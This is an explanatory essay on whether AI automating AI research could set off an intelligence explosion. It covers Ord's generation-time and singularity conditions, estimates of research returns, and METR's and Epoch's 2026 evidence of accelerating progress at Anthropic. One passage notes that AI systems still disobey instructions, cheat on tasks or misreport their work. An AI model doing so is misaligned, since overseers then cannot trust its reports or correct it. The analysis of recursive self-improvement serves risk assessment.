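The rise of humans seemed slow to the people causing it, but chimpanzees had almost no time to adapt to it genetically. Even a useful gene usually needs a thousand generations or more to spread, and chimpanzees have had only about 400 since farming began. If AI systems did all the research, people would be in the chimpanzees' position, although they could at least see the change coming.

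The difference in timescales weakens the analogy between the rise of humans and AI as long as people take part in every round of AI research, because AI then improves at a pace they can follow. If people drop out, the difference mostly changes the units of time, and the analogy largely holds. We cannot learn from the history of apes whether this will happen.

Yudkowsky still compares human brains with those of chimpanzees, as in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. Events since 2021 have fit Christiano's view better. He predicted that coding assistants would go from almost useless to slightly better and keep improving, as they have. But Yudkowsky said at the time that he would not be much surprised by either five years of stagnation or a great leap within two years. His view implied little about the years before an explosion, so steady progress in those years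 is only weak evidence against it.

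## How short can the cycle in which AI improves AI become?

If AI systems did all the research on AI, progress would no longer have to wait for people. Each improvement would still take time, because a system has to make a change, test it and use the improved version to make the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Delayed neutrons made the generation time long in the Chicago reactor.

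The generation time is the length of one turn of the loop, while the doubling time also depends on how much each turn achieves. A loop that takes one month and doubles the ability of AI systems has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it. If every turn takes T months and multiplies ability by m, the doubling time is T/log₂(m) months. The doubling time can shrink because turns get shorter or because each turn achieves more, but only shorter turns could produce a mathematical singularity.

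### From seconds to decades

AI systems can help improve many parts of AI, and one cycle of improvement takes far longer for some parts than for others.

| What AI improves | Time for one turn |
|---|---|
| The software around a model, such as its tools and instructions | Seconds |
| An existing model, through further training | Less than a new training run |
| The next model, through a new training run | Three months or more |
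| Chips, chip factories and power plants | Years |
| The basic method of printing circuits on chips | Decades |

The first and last figures are Ord's. Those for training runs and hardware come from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan and colleagues at universities, research institutes and AI companies. Further training of an existing model should take less time than a new run. AI could also design better chips for existing factories, which would avoid the wait for new factories, but the chips would still have to be made.

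The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent could redesign its own tools every few seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model using the tools stays the same. The slowest loops involve making new chips, which Yudkowsky thinks an AI would turn to last because a chip factory takes so long to repay the investment. The most important loops for a sudden takeoff are therefore probably those of intermediate length, in which AI systems train better models on existing hardware.

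Some discoveries have to come one after another, however many researchers there are. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research and could have hired twice as many researchers, though not easily. He took the fact that it hadn't as a sign that its most profitable discoveries depended on earlier ones. Computers can work through such chains much faster than people. A nonstop conversation with one remark every five seconds would take about 150,000 years to reach a trillion remarks, and a processor from 2013 goes through about a hundred times as many steps in a day. Loops that consist only of calculation could therefore become very short.

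### When does the loop speed up?

Researchers usually model the loop with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A measures the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and k and r are constants. Ord derives r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe research in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in one another's way, for example by making the same discovery twice. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the number of researchers stays the same, any β above zero makes the growth rate fall as A rises.

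Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that A measures how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power. The amount of research labour is then C × A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Putting this in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, this is the first equation again, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β.

The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, or kA^(λ − β). Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but also makes ideas harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. If β is larger than λ, r is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last, although progress never stops. If the two are equal, r is 1 and growth is exponential. If λ is larger, r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A becomes infinite at a fixed date in the formula, as population does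 in Kremer's equation.

In this derivation, A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Ord notes that it doesn't really model growing intelligence. He regards the result as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer.

Researchers mostly estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort and, confusingly, also write as r. The ratio is above 1 whenever Ord's exponent is, and the two are equal if β is 1. A ratio of 2 means software quality doubles twice each time total research effort doubles.

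### Estimates of the returns

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the returns for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9 and are highest for language models. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the ranges for the other two fields extend well below 1, in one case to 0.38.

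Ho and Whitfill acknowledged weaknesses in these figures. Papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. In their figures, the company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field rose about threefold. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year and the returns are about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. They also calculate that a shortage of computing power for experiments could cut all their estimates to a third, which would put them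 all below the threshold.

Chan and colleagues used estimates from papers to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01. Because β is almost 1, Ord's exponent and the ratio λ/β are both about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

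Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, and Chan and colleagues took this as the length of the first doubling. In their calculation, the growth rate is ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This holds only if the returns stay at these levels and nothing else slows progress. The same series of doublings would reach infinity only two months later, so the formula must fail soon after it reaches the tenfold pace.

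A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either exponent, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays at 1.39, β is 0.72, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months. That is still very fast, but the estimate of a year and a half is less robust than the estimate of returns it is based on.

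The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when automation is complete. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. If they were as good as today's best researchers, progress would probably speed up at once, and the 17-month estimate would be too long.

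The estimated returns also have errors in both directions. The estimates come from years when computing power was also growing rapidly, so they may credit software with progress that extra computing power made possible. But most leave out improvements from further training and better tools.

### Capability and efficiency

The standard model assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

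Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and has unlimited labour for them. People still have to do the other half, and research needs both. With the value Tadepalli uses for how well one kind of task can substitute for another, research output could be at most about six times what the human staff could produce alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

If AI can instead do every task, but the available computers supply only as much labour as the human staff, output merely doubles. Greater capability without greater efficiency spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

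The returns to each kind of improvement are the number of times it doubles when total research effort doubles. In the long run, the kind with lower returns limits the pace, so progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. AI doesn't have to take over every task for this to happen, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, and took efficiency from earlier studies. The estimated returns were 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The return for efficiency was lower in 80% of simulations, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of them.

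The model leaves out the computing power that developers need for training and experiments, so the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Its main lesson is that the outcome depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of rates and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

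### Why fixed turns rule out infinity

These equations treat progress as continuous, but every loop in the table advances in steps. A new model contributes nothing to research until its training ends. Even microphone feedback rises in steps. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume jumps each time it arrives.

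Growth in steps behaves very differently from continuous growth. If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², with time in months, it becomes infinite after exactly one month. If A instead increases once a month by its current value squared, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after five months. It grows much faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

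The same is true for any rule of growth if the generation time is fixed, or if it varies but can never fall below some minimum above zero. Only a limited number of turns can finish before any given date, and each one adds a finite amount, so the total is finite.

To reach infinity, the generation time must therefore shrink towards zero, and it must do so quickly enough. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise never does:

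- The generation times of all the infinitely many turns add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who argued that a runner must cover infinitely many ever-shorter distances to finish a race.
- The gains from all the turns add up to more than any finite amount. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

The proof is short. If the first condition fails, only finitely many turns finish before any given date. If the second fails, A never rises above some fixed level, however many turns there are. If both hold, infinitely many turns finish by some fixed date, and they raise A past every level before then.

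A very large gain per turn can't make up for turns that shorten too slowly. Suppose the first turn takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month, and so on. The first ten months contain more than 12,000 turns, but the total time has no limit, so A never becomes infinite, even if each turn multiplies it by 2^A. If the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 months instead, the turns are only slightly shorter, but all of them together take about 101 months. A then becomes infinite by the end of that time, even if the nth turn adds only 1/n.

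Ord concludes that by default we should expect growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, although this is a rare special case in the continuous equations. A shrinking doubling time doesn't show that a singularity is coming. If every turn takes six months and successive turns multiply ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from six months to about three weeks while the generation time stays the same.

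An infinite value of A can make sense, though. If A is the average time between a system's mistakes, it becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes at a certain kind of task, even though the system could still be bad at other things.

### Two years, one year, six months

The best-known argument for a singularity does meet both conditions, because it shortens the turns. In its simplest form, which Ord uses, computer speeds double every two years as long as people do the research. Once AI does the research on those computers, each doubling of speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The total is

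2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and at that point the speed is infinite. The time remaining always equals the length of the last turn, so after the third doubling there are six months left. The twentieth doubling would take two minutes, when computers would already be a million times as fast as at the start. Nobody can design, build and install a new generation of computers in two minutes.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave the original version of this argument. He assumed that the price of computing power halved every four years, and that it would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. His equations reach infinity after 4.6 years if each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the entire human computer science community. With a tenth of that spending,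 they reach it after 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, after 21.5 years.

He concluded only that the scientific community could very probably grow at least 100-fold within the 11 years, and did not take the infinity literally. He compared this growth to presenting the public with a century of advances, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and digital computers, in a single year.

At 17, Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen to the 18-month doubling of computer speeds once computers did the research. If each doubling halved the time to the next, the doublings would take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and computer speed would become infinite after 36 months. He has since given up this version of the argument, partly because he expects better software to matter more than faster chips.

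### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. If a generation originally takes two years, and a tenth of that is waiting that AI can't shorten, then by Amdahl's law no generation can take less than 2.4 months.

If no turn of the cycle can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so computers are 32 times as fast after 46.5 months. The sixth doubling would have taken three weeks but takes a month, as does every doubling after it. From then on growth is exponential, and there is no singularity.

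| Shortest possible turn | Turns stop shortening after | Speed by then | Growth in each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 45 months | 16 times | 16-fold |
| One month | 46.5 months | 32 times | 4,096-fold |
| One week | 47.6 months | 128 times | 4.5-quadrillion-fold |

The floor hardly affects when the turns stop shortening, but it greatly affects what happens afterwards. Growth as fast as in the bottom row could not last a year, since something else would run out first. Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion to have several phases. Progress would speed up while AI takes over the research and the generation time falls, then continue exponentially at a much higher rate for a while, and finally level off near some limit. That limit might be far below the greatest possible intelligence, for example because the training data lack information about many subjects, or because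 the best possible neural network is still much worse than some other design.

### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

For software, the most likely lower limit on the cycle is the time it takes to train a new model. At the tenfold pace Chan and colleagues calculate, a three-month training run would take as long as two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Unless runs became much shorter, the new model would be badly out of date by the time it was ready, and the AI researchers would have to keep working with the old one until then.

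Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this need not stop the acceleration. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI researchers might keep shortening them. But developers can't use the full gain both to shorten a run and to train a better model. If a new method makes training four times as efficient, they can train an equally good model in about three weeks instead of three months, or a much better one in the full three months. They could also split the gain, cutting the run to about six weeks while doubling its effective computing power.

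Ord agrees that shorter training runs could speed up progress for a time, but he expects their length to reach a minimum eventually. Developers can also keep improving an existing model through further training, so not every advance has to wait for a new run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

### Abrupt without a singularity

In the example with a floor of one month, someone who checked the computers once a year would find them no faster after the first year, twice as fast after the second, four times as fast after the third, 64 times as fast after the fourth and 262,144 times as fast after the fifth. The AI researchers would experience a series of monthly improvements, each of the same relative size. To people who work to a yearly schedule, it would look as if little had changed for three years before progress suddenly sped up.

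Such growth would also be abrupt for institutions that respond continuously. With monthly doublings, an institution with a three-year response time would have rules suited to only about 4% of current capability, and a company three months behind the leader would have systems an eighth as fast. These gaps don't depend on whether the growth curve would have reached infinity.

AI progress could become much faster even without an increasing growth rate. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the old human pace, and people would have a tenth of the time to prepare for each new system.

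## Is AI research already speeding up, and which slow steps could hold it back?

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, but people still choose what to research. Two groups concluded in 2026 that AI progress had already sped up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, dated one speedup to 2024, when AI did little of the work. METR found a later speedup inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and thought AI had caused most of it.

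### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tracked four measures of AI ability. Two already existed: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, and METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers built the other two, one from mathematics tests and one from WeirdML, which asks models to write code for machine-learning problems.

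Mathematics tests differ in difficulty, so the researchers could not simply average the marks. They assumed instead that a model answers a question correctly with probability

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and b is 0, a model with an ability of 0 succeeds half the time, one with an ability of 1 succeeds 73% of the time, and one with an ability of 2 succeeds 88% of the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e. A straight line on this scale therefore already means that the odds grow exponentially, and a line that bends upwards means that they grow faster than that.

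The researchers fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. On three of the four measures, other curves clearly beat a single straight line. The best forecasts came from two lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves also did well on individual measures, so the researchers could not determine an exact growth rate.

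WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its results best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can use those checks in training. Epoch AI warns that progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

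AI can hardly have caused this acceleration by doing research, since in January 2025 it wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved. Developers had found a better way to train models and had started letting them use more computing power for each answer. Progress can therefore double or triple in speed without help from AI, which makes later accelerations harder to interpret.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

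Public benchmarks cover only the models that companies release. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, estimates of how efficient the company's methods had become, and surveys of employees, and they held about 15 interviews. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people.

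Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on which models are included and how they are analysed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) both report the main alternatives.

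| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the apparent speed-up is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, which would not make the acceleration smaller than it looks.

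Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump in early 2026, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He argues that unreleased internal models rule that out. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

### How much of it is AI?

METR's researchers had thought progress was unlikely to speed up markedly. Progress depends on growing computing power, and each advance tends to be harder than the last, so speeding up should require some input to grow much faster. They are confident that growth in the computing power used for training had not sped up. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up in progress by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

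If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen to only 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, so AI made research about 1.7 times as fast. With the same 80% share, AI would have made research 1.2 times as fast if the overall pace rose to 1.3 times its earlier level, and 2.1 times as fast if the pace tripled. These are large gains for one year, but far from the tenfold pace that researchers discuss for full automation.

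Employees told METR that AI speeds up their work mostly by assisting them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

### What the public cannot check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

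ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the response of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but says the missing details are commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. He promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

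METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. None of this is evidence that the estimate is wrong, but outsiders can only test the part that rests on published benchmark scores.

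Members of METR's team disagreed among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. They said the true acceleration could be smaller if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or if the AECI gives too much weight to tasks with checkable answers. It could be larger if growth has risen again in recent months, or if benchmark scores understate what the models can do in practice. Benchmarks are also running out of hard questions. Later in November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure in public models too.

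The wording of a company's public statements can also hide a lot. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

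### Counting code and asking staff

Companies also publish measures of how much research their AI systems do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* collects several. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI says practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google says almost all of its work that involves writing code does too.

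These figures measure use, which can grow much faster than results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued from the same figure that AI had plausibly more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve. Others at METR disagreed. Claude had checked Kwa's mathematics, but no human other than Kwa had.

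They disagree about whether more code can make up for a shortage of everything else. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day coding and half on other work, such as deciding what to build, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, the engineer could at most double the output of useful code. So if engineers now write eight times as much code, either most of the extra code is worth little, or the other work has also become faster, or engineers can get more out of the same decisions by writing more code. If research output depends on the square root of the product of code and other work, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives 2.8 times the output. A commenter on Kwa's post described the pessimistic case from experience, saying that teams now test product ideas more quickly but find good ones about as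 often as before.

The largest estimates of the speedup come from staff surveys, which are also the weakest evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) judged an earlier Anthropic survey to be of little use as evidence about risk because its sample was small, its questions were coarse, and previous METR research had shown that people are bad at judging such gains.

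Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test for an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain. If the claim were true, Anthropic should be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, in meetings as well as in coding, with no AI at all. The paper concludes that this is very unlikely.

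A twelvefold gain in personal productivity could be consistent with a mere doubling of progress, because research also needs computing power. If labour counts for a third of research effort and computing power for two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, twelve times as much labour with the same computers raises research effort only 2.3-fold. I would not treat this as confirmation, since both the weights and the survey answers are uncertain.

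Revenue is another imperfect measure of whether AI progress is speeding up. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total would increase the combined growth rate even if neither company grew faster.

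### Can the loop sustain itself?

The oldest sceptical argument is that ideas get harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required far more researchers over time. If AI research is similar, a one-time doubling of its pace will fade unless AI's contribution keeps growing.

As a rough calculation, suppose a company stops adding people and computers while its software efficiency triples each year. At the lower of the two values of β discussed earlier, 0.72, ideas would become harder to find, which would divide the pace of progress by 2.2 each year. The speedup from AI would have to grow 2.2-fold each year to keep the pace steady. METR's estimates imply that AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 in total, which is enough to speed up a company that is also adding staff and computers, but not enough to sustain the loop alone.

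With full automation, however, a threefold gain in efficiency would also triple the AI workforce, which is more than the 2.2-fold increase in research effort needed to keep progress steady. With the higher value of β, 1.01, the larger workforce would almost exactly offset the growing difficulty of research, provided the extra researchers did not get in one another's way. Chan and colleagues also judge that the gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

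METR looked at algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments at Anthropic. It saw no sign of strongly diminishing returns, and no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR says it is not confident in its view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers cannot check that view, because the details are among the parts that Anthropic removed.

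### Computing power for experiments

A new idea for training a model is of little use until somebody tests it, and tests use the same scarce chips as other AI work. Whether the chip shortage would stop an intelligence explosion depends largely on how big the tests have to be.

A hypothetical company has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month, each a hundredth the size of its largest training run. It then quadruples both its computing power and the size of its largest run. If useful experiments must grow with the largest run, the company can still do only 100 a month. If they can stay the same size, it can do 400, and if experiments a hundredth of the original size are just as informative, it can do 40,000. In the first case, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

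Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on leading AI companies to estimate how far researchers' labour can replace computing power. They found that it could largely do so if experiments can stay small, but hardly at all if experiments must grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues write that, under the second assumption, the limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is impossible.

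Nobody knows which assumption is right. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale, where methods sometimes behave differently. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI could look for better ways to do so. If it found them, this slow step would become faster without more chips.

### Training runs

The largest training runs can take three months or more, and we have no direct evidence of how much this slows progress. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026 (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in METR's assessment), but this doesn't necessarily mean that long training runs have little effect on progress.

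A company can overlap its training runs, however. If each run takes three months and a new one starts every month, a new model appears every month, which gives researchers better tools sooner and lets them correct mistakes. But the earliest run that can use a discovery made with the July model starts in August and ends in November, so it still takes at least three months to get from one model to a successor that it helped to design.

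The main way to avoid the wait for a new model is to train an existing one further. This works best where the model can practise and get quick feedback, so the supply of data is important.

### Data

Companies trained earlier language models mostly on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite projections that the supply of such text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Experts can also write training examples, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a system that is better than they are.

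Developers have partly replaced both with synthetic data. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks which ones succeed, and the model learns from the results. This works well in mathematics and coding because answers are easy to check. AI research has a similar advantage, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the resulting model improves.

Useful data can be slow to collect in biology, where a cell culture may take weeks to produce a noisy result. A lack of data could therefore slow progress much more in some fields than in others. AI might become much better at AI research while its abilities in medicine or engineering advanced more slowly, and benchmarks made up of checkable tasks would not show the difference. This is one reason METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and considers the link to wider abilities uncertain.

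### Tasks that resist automation

As AI takes over more of the work, the remaining work takes up a growing share of people's time, as Amdahl's law implies. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, so someone has to check their work.

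In Tadepalli's model, AI that could do 26% of all research tasks could raise output at most about 2.2-fold while people did the rest. That is close to METR's estimate of the overall speed-up, but partly by coincidence. Anthropic's 26% is the share of work that AI completes under light supervision, and AI also helps people with much of the other 74%.

The limit rises steeply as the share of automated tasks grows, so Chan and colleagues think that hard tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. They rely on a study in which Davidson and others considered automation in both software and hardware research and showed that this could happen in principle. There are no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how strongly they will hold back the others. The best evidence against a hard limit is that AI systems keep acquiring skills that once seemed to need human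 judgement. In some situations they are now better than people at predicting which research ideas will work.

### Chip factories and power

Building factories and power plants takes years, and better software can't remove that wait. AI companies are already investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. This investment has made computing power grow quickly, and the measured pace of research depends partly on that growth.

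By Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, if the supply of chips and power stopped growing, labour would have to grow more than 30-fold a year to keep research effort growing at its recent rate of about 3.2-fold a year. Only AI could supply that much labour, and AI runs on chips too, so the whole increase would have to come from models that do more with the same computers.

Construction time therefore does little to slow a short, software-driven acceleration, but it strongly limits growth that has to continue for years. METR found no obstacle within 12 months, but this doesn't show whether construction would limit growth over a longer period, because next year's chips will come almost entirely from factories that already exist. Construction would also become a limit sooner if experiments turned out to need ever more computing power.

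### Forecasts after November

METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research.

Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly, because he had already moved it towards a faster takeoff. Other people's surprise surprised him more, since companies had been making similar claims for months. He thinks progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years, and that a naive extrapolation would put full automation of AI research less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit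 a bottleneck.

Todd, quoted on thezvi, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and got a later date. He projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

These dates depend on the assumed curve as much as on the data. A standard S-shaped curve through 1% in March and 26% in August would reach 99% by about April 2027. But the same two points fit a curve that rises quickly to 80% and then takes years to cover the remaining tasks, which are presumably the hardest. METR's eight-parameter model, published earlier in 2026, projected 99% automation in about 2032.

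## How quickly do institutions act, and does their slowness hold AI back?

Todd extrapolates that Claude will be doing nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. The European Union's first requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will take effect in December 2027. The European Commission proposed them in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

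A slow institution, such as a regulator conducting a review, holds a technology back only if the technology has to wait for it; otherwise, the institution falls behind.

### The pacing problem

In his 1922 book *Social Change*, the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in technology and the later adjustment of the customs and laws that depend on it. One of his examples was industrial accidents. By about 1870 machines were injuring many American factory workers, but to get compensation they still had to sue their employer and prove fault, a rule suited to the small workshops that factories had replaced. Most states passed compensation laws only after 1910, some forty years later.

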